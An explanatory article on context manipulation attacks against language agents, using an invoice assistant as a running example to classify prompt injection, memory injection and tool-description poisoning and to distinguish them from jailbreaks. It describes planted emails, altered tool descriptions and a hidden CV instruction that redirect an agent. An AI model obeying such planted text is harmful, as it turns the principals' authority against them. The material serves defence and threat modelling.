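# Context manipulation attacks on language agents: prompt injection, memory injection and how to classify them

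## Mapping what an agent reads and remembers

Context manipulation is a class of attacks on language agents. A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and carries them out through tools. The model's context is all the text it receives when it chooses its next action. An attacker who can alter part of that text may be able to turn the agent against its principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow, usually its user and the operator that runs it. The attacker can plant text in the agent's current input, which is called prompt injection, or plant content in the memory the agent keeps for later tasks, which is called memory injection.

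An attacker often needs no access to the model or the machine it runs on, because placing text where the model will read it can be enough. A threat model for an agent (an account of who might attack it and how) therefore starts with a list of the sources of that text and the people who can write to each.

An assistant might read a small company's email and send out its invoices. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent memory, describes a hostile email to an agent of this kind that misstates the user's preference about where invoices should go. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every invoice from then on.

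### The agent loop

An agent calls its model repeatedly. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as two nested loops, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its main example. The outer loop waits for a message from the user and adds it to the context. In the inner loop, the program sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, specifying the tool's name and arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The inner loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and most other popular agents use the same design.

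Suppose the owner asks the invoice assistant to bill a client for March. In its first reply, the model requests the client's recent messages from the mail tool. The program fetches them and adds them to the context. The model requests the client's rates in its second reply, calls the mail tool to send the finished invoice in its third, and reports to the owner that the job is done in its last.

In this design the model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must send the whole history each time. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and that one user message could trigger hundreds of tool calls. An email that enters the context at the second call is therefore still there at the fortieth.

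### Who can write to each part

Every call begins with the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions from the agent's developer. The user's request comes later. These two principals, the developer and the user, write these parts themselves, although a user can always paste in text from somebody else.

The program also sends the model a description of each available tool in ordinary language. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, count these descriptions as part of the system prompt and hence as the developer's work. That holds for tools the developer built, but the tool list that Bolin prints for Codex also includes one that the user added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside servers offer tools to agents. Whoever runs the server writes the description and can rewrite it later. The *Tools*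 page of the MCP specification (2026) expressly allows a server's tool list to change over time.

Microsoft (2026) illustrates what can follow with a scenario about an agent that answers questions about vendor invoices. The finance team approves an outside tool for checking bank details, and a developer later updates the tool's server. The tool's name and visible summary stay the same, but its description now contains a hidden instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with the next call. If a changed description doesn't require new approval, the new text takes effect immediately. Microsoft advises reviewing such changes as strictly as changes to the system prompt, which seems right, since the model receives both as guidance on how to act.

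Text from outsiders mostly reaches an agent through tool results. Choi and colleagues sort the fields of a fetched email by who controls them. The mail service generates the message's identifier and sender field, while the attacker controls the subject and body. All four reach the model in one block, separated only by punctuation. This division assumes that the mail service is honest, and the sender field is only as reliable as the service's checks against forgery. In a post on tool annotations, which are labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends treating anything external as a potential source of untrusted content. The labels need the same caution, because a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files.

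Retrieved documents come from a collection the agent can search. For the invoice assistant, that might be a shared folder of contracts and price lists, in which case anyone who can edit the folder can write to the context. Other agents can also write to the context. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes other agents' contributions in what an agent may observe, and Tirmazi and colleagues note that a tool may itself be an agent. A message from another agent has a known sender, but its content may come from a web page the sender read.

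### One sequence of tokens

The model receives these texts as one string, though a person would see separate documents by separate authors. Before each call, software splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) call the result "a single flattened token sequence" in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*.

Developers use special tokens to assign each stretch of text a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, and the model should give some roles more weight than others. In OpenAI's interface, the order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant. The tokens vary considerably between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents. A single role can also cover text from several writers. In the notation of *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), tool descriptions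 belong to the system role, and tool results can belong to the user role. A stranger's email returned by a tool may therefore have the same role as the owner's request, and an outside supplier's tool description may have a higher-priority role.

The labels also don't constrain what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts language models with databases. A developer can pass a user's input to a database as a separate parameter, which the database engine will never run as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and only its training can stop it from treating a sentence in an email as an instruction.

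In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weakly role tags determine the role a model assigns to text. They trained a classifier to identify that role from the model's internal activity. The training passages were identical under every role tag, so the classifier could learn only from the effect of the tags. They then put an entire harmless conversation about gardening inside user tags. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, the classifier still gave the passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. That model is small and now old, but style also outweighed tags in the other models they tested.

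### Long-term memory and retrieval

Dash and colleagues divide an agent's memory into short-term and long-term. Short-term memory is the context of the current session, which is lost when the session ends, while long-term memory is a store that remains. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists files, databases, logs, vector indexes and skill repositories as the usual places for long-term memory.

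The store can hold facts, past experience and procedures. For the invoice assistant, a fact might be that the owner wants invoices sent as PDFs. A record of experience might be that one client's server rejected a large attachment in May and that a link worked instead. A procedure would be the steps for billing a new client, saved so that the agent can load and follow them. Developers often call a saved procedure a skill. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) uses the psychologists' terms semantic, episodic and procedural memory for much the same division. Hu and colleagues instead list factual, experiential and working memory, where working memory is what the agent needs for its current task.

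People can write skills by hand, and some agents also write their own from a task they have just finished. Dash and colleagues found that nothing inspects what the agent writes before it is stored. They rate procedures as a higher-impact target than facts or experience, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does.

Retrieval is the step that brings stored text back into the context. Yang and colleagues describe the cycle with two functions. Let Mₜ be the state of the memory after session t, xₜ the user's request in that session, and τₜ the full record of the session, tool results included. Then

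cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where ρ is retrieval, U is writing, and cₜ is the text that comes back. A simple version of ρ turns the request and every stored entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the entries closest to the request. The program joins cₜ to the user's request before the model starts work.

Since τₜ contains whatever the tools returned, U can draw on a stranger's email as easily as on the owner's instructions, and ρ later returns the resulting text beside the owner's own words. The text may change considerably in between, because memory systems extract what looks useful, merge similar entries and resolve conflicts between them. Dash and colleagues observe that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. The routes from context to store, which they call write channels, differ from agent to agent.

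Document retrieval uses much the same mechanisms as memory. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two by origin, since someone outside the agent maintains a document collection, while memory builds up from the agent's own interactions. They acknowledge that this distinction has blurred. For security, the useful question about either store is who can add to it.

### Compaction

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a long task will exceed that limit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the agent pauses while a model summarises the history so far, then continues with the summary in place of the history. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction usually starts when the window is 90–95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes agents that compact well before the window is full, because a model reasons less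 well as its input grows.

After that, the agent's only record of the replaced material is the summary, and the next summary builds on it, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains. The full transcript usually survives in storage, and an agent could summarise it afresh for every query. But Tirmazi and colleagues estimated that for a session of 800,000 tokens on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to generate. Deployed agents therefore keep using the summary they already have.

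Summarizing an agent's context can lose information it needs later. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. The answers were close to random guessing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) objects that prose summaries also erase provenance, mainly because the agent then cannot retrace its own reasoning, but the security problem is at least as bad. Dash and colleagues found that compaction prompts typically do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. A claim from a stranger's email and a sentence the owner typed can therefore appear side by side in the summary, with nothing to show which is which. The summary cannot always be read in full, because the compaction service that Bolin describes for Codex returns part of its result encrypted. Some agents also save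 the compacted result to long-term memory.

### The invoice assistant, with and without memory

On Monday the owner asks the assistant to go through the new mail and send one invoice. One message, from a stranger, contains a false statement about where the owner wants invoices to go. The mail tool returns the message, and it enters the context like any other tool output. If the model takes the statement for a genuine preference, it sends Monday's invoice to the wrong address. Without long-term memory, the email can affect only that session. It leaves the context when the session closes, so the attacker has to get the agent to read it again to affect a later one.

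If the assistant has memory, it may save the false preference at the end of the session as a fact about its owner. When the owner asks for another invoice on Thursday, the stranger's email is not in the new context. But the stored entry is also about invoices, so retrieval is likely to return it as a fact about the owner. The same can happen the week after, with no further work by the attacker.

A cautious reviewer will trust each part of the context no more than they trust its least trusted writer. Applying this rule to this assistant gives the following trust levels.

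| Part of the context | Who can write to it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | High |
| User request | The owner | High, except for text pasted from elsewhere |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or the supplier of an outside tool | That of the supplier, reviewed at every change |
| Tool results: sender and message identifier | The mail service | High, if the service checks for forged senders |
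| Tool results: subject, body, attachments | Anyone who can send the company an email | None |
| Retrieved contracts and price lists | Anyone who can edit the shared folder | That of the least trusted editor |
| Stored facts and experience | The agent, drawing on any text from earlier sessions | Unknown unless the entry records its source |
| Skills | Whoever wrote them by hand, or the agent after a finished task | That of the author, or unknown if the agent wrote them |
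| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and indirectly the authors of what it read | That of the least trusted text the other agent read |
| Summary left by compaction | A model, drawing on every part above | That of the least trusted text it replaced |

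## Deciding whether an attack is context manipulation

Outsiders write much of the invoice assistant's context, and most of them mean no harm. For example, a client might email to say that it has moved and wants invoices sent to its new office. That message changes where the assistant sends the next invoice, as the owner would want. The stranger's false statement about invoices arrives the same way and has much the same effect, so a reviewer needs a definition of context manipulation that includes the stranger's message but not the client's.

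Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) introduced the concept of context manipulation and defined it formally in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They studied agents that handle cryptocurrency, but the definition applies to any agent with tools and a memory.

### The formal definition

The definition divides the context at time t into four parts:

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

Here pₜ is the user's prompt, dₜ is external data such as tool responses, k is static knowledge and hₜ is the history of past interactions. (cₜ now stands for the whole context, not just the retrieved text as in the earlier memory equations.) For the invoice assistant, pₜ is the owner's request, dₜ includes the emails it has fetched, and hₜ includes what it has stored from earlier sessions. A table of tax rates that the developer loaded in advance would belong to k.

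The agent's policy assigns a probability P(a | cₜ) to each possible sequence of actions a, and the agent carries out the most probable one. Its actions then change the next context by adding messages to the history and tool results to the data.

An attacker makes a change δ to the context, which produces

c* = cₜ ⊕ δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

The symbol ⊕ means that malicious content is inserted into one or more of the four parts, and β limits the size of the change. The attacker chooses a sequence of actions a* and wants P(a* | c*) to be high. The definition also requires a* to be outside a set, Aˡ(cₜ). Patlan and colleagues do not explain this set in their main text, but it can only sensibly mean the actions that are legitimate in the unaltered context.

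Suppose that, with a clean mailbox, the assistant sends March's invoice to the client with probability 0.97 and to the stranger with probability close to zero. The stranger's email then raises the probability of sending it to the stranger to 0.6. The probability of sending it to the client is now at most 0.4, so an agent that always takes the most probable action sends the invoice to the stranger. Many deployed agents sample from the probabilities instead, so a much smaller rise can do damage. If each invoice has a 0.1 probability of going to the stranger, an assistant that sends ten invoices a week misdirects one of them on average.

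Since the definition describes what the attacker is trying to achieve, a failed attempt still belongs to the class.

### Four attacks on the invoice assistant

The named attacks differ in which part of the context the attacker changes. Direct prompt injection changes the prompt:

c* = (pₜ ⊕ δ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

If only the owner can type to the assistant, the attacker must get into the owner's account or persuade the owner to paste something in. A fraudster could offer a ready-made prompt for chasing late payers, with a line near the end that tells the assistant to copy the fraudster on every invoice. The owner who pastes it in is the victim of the attack. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so d'Oleire Uquillas's description of direct injection as "your typical jailbreak", in a Princeton explainer of the research, does not fit this case.

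Indirect prompt injection changes the external data:

c* = (pₜ, dₜ ⊕ δ, k, hₜ)

Monday's email from the stranger is an example of this type. Patlan and colleagues describe the type in words as poisoning data sources with malicious instructions, but the email contains only a false statement about what the owner prefers. Their formula still covers it, and is the better guide here, because instruction injection and data injection both change dₜ.

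In direct memory injection, the attacker writes to the memory store itself:

c* = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ ⊕ δ)

An attacker can plant an entry directly in an agent's memory database without involving the model, but this requires write access. The attacker might get that access through badly set permissions, a compromised system or an insider. A former employee whose database password still works could write in the database that the owner wants invoices sent to a new address.

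Indirect memory injection needs no such access, because the attacker manipulates an earlier context and the agent saves the result:

c* = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ₋₁ ⊕ c*ₜ₋₁)

On Thursday the owner's request is genuine and the new mail is harmless, but the history contains what the assistant saved on Monday. The stranger's email is therefore an indirect prompt injection on Monday and a memory injection from then on.

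The last formula joins the whole manipulated context to the old history. This fits ElizaOS, the open-source agent framework that Patlan and colleagues attacked, because it keeps its entire conversation history. The formula fits the invoice assistant less well, since that assistant saves only what its writing step selects. Replacing ⊕ with the writing function U from Yang and colleagues' account of memory would describe this selective saving better. The formula also rests on the assumption that stored entries are retrieved, but a false entry has no effect if it never returns to the context.

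### The 2026 revision

Patlan and colleagues replaced the definition's formulas with prose for the Financial Cryptography 2026 conference. They kept the four attacks but now divide them into prompt injection and memory injection, each with a direct and an indirect form. They also changed the substance of the definition in several places.

The context is now defined as all the information used to generate a response, which "typically includes" the same four parts. This looser wording covers tool descriptions and messages from other agents, which did not clearly fit any of the original four. The interface of the targeted component, rather than a size limit, now constrains what the attacker can insert. A new threat model for memory injection addresses the earlier gap about retrieval by requiring that the attacker can get content written to the store and can rely on the system to retrieve it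 later.

The change to the attacker's goal is harder to judge. The 2025 formula required an action outside the legitimate set, while the revision requires one chosen by the attacker "that would be unlikely under a clean context". The new condition is easier to check, because a tester can compare the agent's behavior with and without the planted text. It also fixes a flaw in the original, which required only that the bad action be probable after the attacker changed the context. An assistant that already sent half its invoices to the wrong place by mistake would have met that condition before any attack.

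But the client's email about a genuine change of address also makes a previously unlikely action likely, and the client chose that action. Only the word "malicious" in the new wording's description of the change excludes this email from the class. A workable definition needs to combine both versions, requiring that the action be unlikely without the change and that the principals object to the action.

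### Where the terms came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The earliest paper on it that Patlan and colleagues cite is *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published that November. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this form, the attacker plants instructions in material that an application will retrieve, without ever prompting the model directly.

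Attacks on stored text followed in 2024. In February, *PoisonedRAG* described planting false passages in a document collection to produce wrong answers. In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT add false memories or delete existing ones. In July, *AgentPoison* added a way to optimise trigger phrases so that an agent is more likely to retrieve the poisoned entries.

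Patlan and colleagues present memory injection as a new threat and name Rehberger's post as the closest earlier work. Dong and colleagues had also used the term "memory injection attack" in the title of a March 2025 paper. Patlan and colleagues' more original contribution is to treat a hostile email and a false memory as changes to different parts of the agent's context.

*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) introduces a separate name for encoded payloads that sit in a memory store or vector database, sometimes for several sessions, until a condition triggers them. According to the paper, these attacks "differ fundamentally" from traditional prompt injection. The delay is a difference, but memory injection already covers it. Encoding and trigger conditions are properties of the payload, and an attacker could put the same payload in an ordinary email, so a threat model can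 record them without a new class.

### Gaps in the definition

None of the named attacks changes k, although the general formula allows it, since δ may enter any part of the context. Someone who poisons a knowledge base may change k. Patlan and colleagues discuss such poisoning as related work and contrast it with memory injection because a knowledge base is external to the agent's own history. How to classify a false entry in the company's price list therefore depends on how the assistant gets the list. If the developer loaded it into the assistant at the start, the entry alters k and the attack has no name. If the assistant looks the price up in a shared folder, the entry is external data and the attack is indirect prompt injection.

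The system prompt is harder to classify. When Patlan and colleagues map ElizaOS onto their framework, they assign its character file, which describes the agent's personality and serves as a system prompt, to the decision engine. On that reading, rewriting the file changes the agent's policy but not its context. They mention a demonstration in which hackers rewrote such files to promote fraudulent tokens, but they distinguish it from their own attack on stored context. A threat model should nonetheless count changes to the system prompt as context manipulation, because the system prompt is part of the context.

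The symbol k also has no time index, so the formula represents developer-side text as fixed. That assumption is unsafe because a supplier could rewrite a tool's description after the tool has been approved, as in Microsoft's scenario.

The size limit has a different problem, because Patlan and colleagues specify neither a measure nor a value for β. Research on image classifiers uses similar limits to keep an altered picture looking the same to a person, but text has no agreed equivalent. Counting changed characters would make altering one digit of a bank account number the smallest possible attack, though it could divert an entire payment. A forty-page attachment that the model ignores would be one of the largest. The 2026 wording about interfaces is more useful because a reviewer can write the constraint down. For example, an outsider sending an email can control the subject and body but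 not the message identifier.

The hardest term to apply is "legitimate", because it depends on what the principals want, and the context may not show that. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence for agents, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do what Alice asked in her email. The agent should then follow the instructions in Alice's email, but the same instructions from a stranger would be an attack.

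The wording of a message does little to show whether it is a context manipulation attack. In 2025, a reply on the social network X, phrased as an ordinary request, made an ElizaOS agent send cryptocurrency to an attacker. Principals may also disagree. If the owner asks for a 20% discount on an invoice and the operator has capped discounts at 10%, granting the discount is legitimate to the owner but not to the operator. Before applying the definition, a reviewer has to write down whose wishes decide which questions.

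### False pages and honest mistakes

Suppose the client's own website still lists its old office. The assistant reads the page and sends the invoice there. The external data was false and the owner didn't want the result, so the harm is the same as if a fraudster had written the page. But nobody chose the bad action or tried to bring it about. Both versions of the definition require an adversary, so this isn't context manipulation.

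An attack can be context manipulation even if it plants no instructions. Patlan and colleagues describe a scheme in which an attacker opens many fake accounts and uses them to praise a token. A trading agent that relies on social media sentiment buys the token at an inflated price, and the attacker sells. The posts need not contain any instructions, and they might fool human investors just as well. The scheme still counts as context manipulation because the attacker uses the posts to change dₜ and produce an action that the attacker chose and the agent's owner would reject.

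A page written in good faith can also become part of an attack. A fraudster who has taken over the client's old office might send the assistant a link to the outdated page. This counts as context manipulation because the fraudster deliberately brought the page into the context.

The writer's motive matters mainly when someone has to classify an incident after the event, often without knowing why a page was wrong. A threat model assumes an attacker from the start, so its author can ask what a hostile writer could do with each source and ignore actual writers' motives. Checking whether external data is true will often help against false pages, whether deliberate or mistaken.

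### Narrower and rival definitions

Weng and colleagues define a narrower attack, which they call context-aware prompt injection. Let q be the user's request, Cₜ the material the agent has read while working on it, and π the policy that picks the next action. The attacker adds a payload, written to suit the task, to one relevant item in Cₜ, which turns it into C′ₜ. The attack succeeds when

π(q, C′ₜ) ≢ π(q, Cₜ)

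where ≢ means that the two actions are not equivalent for the purposes of the task. If the owner asks the assistant to bill a client at the address in its latest email, a payload in that email succeeds when the assistant does something materially different from what it would have done without it.

The payload can arrive through retrieved documents, tool results, memory records, installed skills, tool descriptions or messages from other agents. This list is more complete than the four-part context and makes clear where tool descriptions and skills belong. It also makes memory injection a form of indirect prompt injection, whereas Patlan and colleagues treat the two as parallel categories. The list excludes direct injection because Weng and colleagues assume that users do not attack their own tasks. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant with one owner, but not for an agent that takes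 requests from a whole chat channel. It also does not account for an owner who pastes in a fraudster's text.

Weng and colleagues' formula avoids the problem of legitimacy by comparing the agent's next action with and without the payload. However, any material change counts as a success for the attacker, even if a clumsy payload makes the assistant suspicious and it stops to ask the owner what to do. In their experiments, Weng and colleagues use a stricter standard that is closer to Patlan and colleagues' approach, and count an attack only when the payload achieves its goal.

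OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, two of which cover these attacks. Prompt injection is first on the list for applications built on language models. The list for agents, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025, has separate entries for Agent Goal Hijack, which includes hidden prompts, and for Memory and Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks summarises the second as attackers poisoning document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger hidden behaviour "across sessions or agents". This entry is distinguished by persistence. Its co-lead explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that an agent seeing something malicious once is only part of the problem, because the corrupted context stays available and keeps shaping what the agent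 plans and does.

The split between the two lists has since become less clear. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the August 2026 edition of the first list covers only models that serve as components of an application, while models that act, using tools and memory, fall under the agent list. But the same edition widened prompt injection to include payloads that persist in memory, so the false preference that the invoice assistant saved on Monday now fits an entry on each list.

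MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also makes persistence central. In the technique *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an adversary persistently changes an agent's behaviour by manipulating the context of its model. Its varieties include *Memory*, in which the change carries into future sessions, and *Thread*, in which it lasts for the rest of a conversation. An attacker can achieve either through direct or indirect prompt injection, so MITRE treats injection as the means and poisoning as the lasting result. This describes the stranger's email well because it separates how the false preference got in from the lasting change that resulted.

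The *Thread* variety is hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt injection, though. Almost any payload an agent reads stays in its context until the session ends or compaction removes it. If a payload only has to last for the rest of a thread to count as context poisoning, most indirect prompt injections against agents also qualify.

MITRE lists further techniques for cases that the four-part definition handles poorly. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers malicious content placed where an agent's tools will retrieve it, and explicitly includes both planted instructions and false or misleading information. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with the tools, including their descriptions.

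### One class or several

The case for one broad class is that the attacks share a cause, since the model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, and that one attack can turn into another, as the stranger's email does. A team that treats prompt injection and memory injection as unrelated may protect the mailbox and the database but make no one responsible for the step that copies from one to the other. A broad class also gives a reviewer a reason to examine parts of the context that have no well-known attack yet, such as k.

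Splitting these attacks across categories also distorts incident counts. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk for OWASP's 2026 list, but Invicti reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to good defences. Classification may also contribute, since an analyst could record an injection that led to an unwanted payment as excessive agency, the third entry on the same list.

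However, the class groups very different attackers together. Anyone with an email account can attempt indirect prompt injection, but direct memory injection requires write access to a database, and the first remedy is the usual one of fixing the permissions. Memory injection also usually worked far more often than prompt injection on the models from 2024 and early 2025 that Patlan and colleagues tested. A single success rate for context manipulation would have hidden this difference.

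The broad class therefore works best for deciding what a threat model has to cover. It is too coarse for estimating risk or choosing a defence. For those, a reviewer still has to record which part of the context the attacker changed, how they reached it and how long the change lasts.

### A membership test

An event is context manipulation if it meets all four of these conditions.

1. Somebody changed, or tried to change, what the model receives, in any part of the context. A tampered mail program that redirects an invoice after the model has chosen the right address fails this condition.
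2. They did so to deceive or misdirect whoever acts on the text. The client's outdated website fails here.
3. The change makes an action likely that the agent would otherwise be unlikely to take, or its author hoped that it would. A forged reminder to send an invoice that was due to go out anyway, to the right address, fails here.
4. The principals would object to the action if they knew who had supplied the text and why. A client's request to hold back an invoice until its new office opens fails here if the owner is happy to wait.

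## Telling context manipulation from a jailbreak

A user who wants a napalm recipe may invent a story to get it from a model whose developer trained it to refuse. The story changes the model's input and makes a forbidden answer likely, so this jailbreak resembles the stranger's email to the invoice assistant. People often use one name for both, and a team that does so may buy protection against jailbreaks but leave its agent open to hostile emails.

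In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Simon Willison describes a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of one.

### Five points of comparison

| Point | Jailbreak | Context manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | Usually an outsider, sometimes a user |
| Who is harmed | The model's developer, or people whom the output helps the user to hurt | The agent's principals |
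| Which boundary fails | The content policy of the model's developer | A principal's authority over the agent |
| Whether the act is harmful in itself | Usually | Often not |
| How long the effect lasts | While the text is in the context | The same for prompt injection, but across sessions for memory injection |

The model's developer is the company that trained the model, which is often not the company that built the agent.

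The boundary is the most reliable of the five points. Duration is the least reliable, because it mainly separates memory injection from everything else. Dash and colleagues point out that jailbreaks and prompt injections both need the payload in the context every time. A reviewer who knows only that an effect ended with the session therefore can't tell whether a jailbreak or a hostile email caused it.

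The harm from jailbreaks has also changed since people first drew the distinction. In March 2024 Willison thought they usually caused embarrassment, when a user published a screenshot of something the model should not have written. The worst case, helping someone commit a real crime, was theoretical, and he could not recall an example. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. In a statement Willison quotes, the company said it understood the reason to be a method of jailbreaking Fable 5. A jailbreak can now have serious consequences for a model's developer, so low stakes are no longer a good way to identify one.

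In the same case, it is harder to judge whether the act is harmful in itself. Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the testers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model had worked as intended, since defenders find and fix flaws every day. The two sides disagreed about what a model may produce for its own user. Neither suggested that the request had come from anyone else, so the dispute was about a jailbreak, not injection.

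### One sentence in several settings

The wording of a request is even less useful than its harmfulness for telling context manipulation from a jailbreak. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Send the completed report to the address below." Suppose the invoice assistant reads this sentence while working on the company's quarterly sales report.

If the owner types the sentence above an address, it is a command from a principal, and the assistant should send the report.

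The sentence might instead stand at the end of a document that the owner has asked the assistant to summarise. The owner then expects the summary to mention the sentence, and the assistant should not act on it. If the assistant sends the report anyway, that is a mistake but not necessarily an attack, because the document could be a form written for human applicants. Willison describes a harmless case from 2024, in which a chatbot answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil because it had retrieved release notes for his software that included a sample prompt asking a model to play one. But the sentence is an instruction injection if a stranger wrote it in the hope that an assistant would obey it.

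If the owner asks the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence becomes a legitimate command, because the owner has delegated some authority to whoever wrote the document. Chang and colleagues add that the user's task and the system's policy still limit that authority. Another line in the same document telling the assistant to delete the company's sales records would still be illegitimate.

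An attacker can exploit this setting with a data injection, by replacing only the address underneath the sentence. The instruction is still the one the owner meant the assistant to follow, but the assistant treats the planted address as trusted data.

A request to send a report can even be part of a jailbreak. A user might trick the model into writing a guide to making a nerve agent, call it a report and ask the model to send it somewhere. The violation is the report's content, because the user is allowed to have reports sent.

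Knowing the sender helps, but it is not enough. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, an email asks for details of a company's share offering, which may be a fair request from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. But a dishonest colleague can send a malicious instruction from an account the system trusts, and Chang and colleagues count that as prompt injection too. To classify an instruction, a reviewer has to know what the principals asked for, who wrote the text and what that writer was entitled to order, and a filter that reads only the instruction has none of this information.

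### Why refusal training does not cover injection

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests because of what they ask for. Let x be the requested act and o the party that the request comes from. A rule based on content alone is a function r(x), equal to 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The right answer for an agent depends on both variables, so call it g(x, o). When x is paying an invoice,

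g(x, owner) = 0 and g(x, stranger) = 1

but r(x) has the same value in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. If an assistant receives 1,000 payment requests in a year and attackers planted five of them, the rule will either pay all five attackers or refuse 995 genuine requests. Training on more examples of harmful requests doesn't help, because paying an invoice is an ordinary act and only its origin is wrong.

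The attack on ElizaOS through a reply on X had this form, since the wallet's owner could have requested the same transfer in the same words. Patlan and colleagues, who ran the attack, stopped it by having the program wrap replies in tags and telling the model to treat the tagged text as untrusted data. This defence gives the model information about o without asking it to judge whether a transfer is harmful. It did not stop their later attacks through memory.

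Filters have the same limitation as refusal training. Willison warns that a filter trained on known jailbreaks may block a sentimental story written to extract a napalm recipe but still pass an email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. Refusal training helps when the planted request is one the model would refuse from anyone, such as writing malware, but an attacker who wants money or documents rarely needs to make such a request.

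Developers can also train a model to consider where text comes from. One method David C lists is training models to prioritize real instructions over anything in data that resembles one, which has a different aim from training them to refuse. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had rewarded its browsing agent's model for ignoring malicious instructions, but he still called prompt injection an unsolved problem. This kind of training relies on the model's ability to distinguish whose text it is reading, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that a text's style could outweigh its role tags in the models they tested.

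### The confused deputy

David C argues that security teams should treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem rather than as a relative of SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker gets to use powers the attacker lacks, on the attacker's behalf. The stranger cannot send the company's invoices, but can get the assistant to misdirect one using the authority that the owner gave the assistant.

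One of David C's examples is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. Recruiters approve candidates all the time, so the act itself wouldn't trigger a refusal, but here the candidate has made a decision that belongs to the recruiter.

An ordinary jailbreak doesn't fit this description. A user who persuades a model to give a napalm recipe isn't using another principal's authority, because the agent's other principals have no special right to the recipe either.

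Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check who is behind each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable internal boundary where they could make that check. On this view, the vulnerability exists before any attack, as soon as a developer combines trusted instructions with untrusted text and relies on the model's answer as if the two had stayed separate. A reviewer should assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

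David C recommends a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at for limiting that damage. While a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send invoices, since the stranger cannot send them. But the owner may ask the assistant to bill a client at the address in the client's latest email. A strict version of the rule would stop this, because the assistant has to read an outsider's text and then do something the outsider could not do. Chang and colleagues make the same point about blocking untrusted sources altogether, since those sources may hold information the task needs.

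### The dispute over terms

Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an application joins untrusted input to trusted database code. By his test, an attack is prompt injection only if it mixes trusted and untrusted text. The test works for a model with no system prompt. It is less useful for agents, because every call to the model joins text from several writers, so a jailbreak typed into an agent, such as a napalm story, would count as prompt injection. The result also depends on whom the application trusts. In Willison's early example of a translation app, the user's text was untrusted, while in a personal assistant the user's text is trusted.

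The meaning of "prompt injection" has also drifted. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people now take it to mean typing a trick directly into a model. He argues that developers who understand it that way often ignore prompt injection because they don't see a model's embarrassing answers about napalm as their problem.

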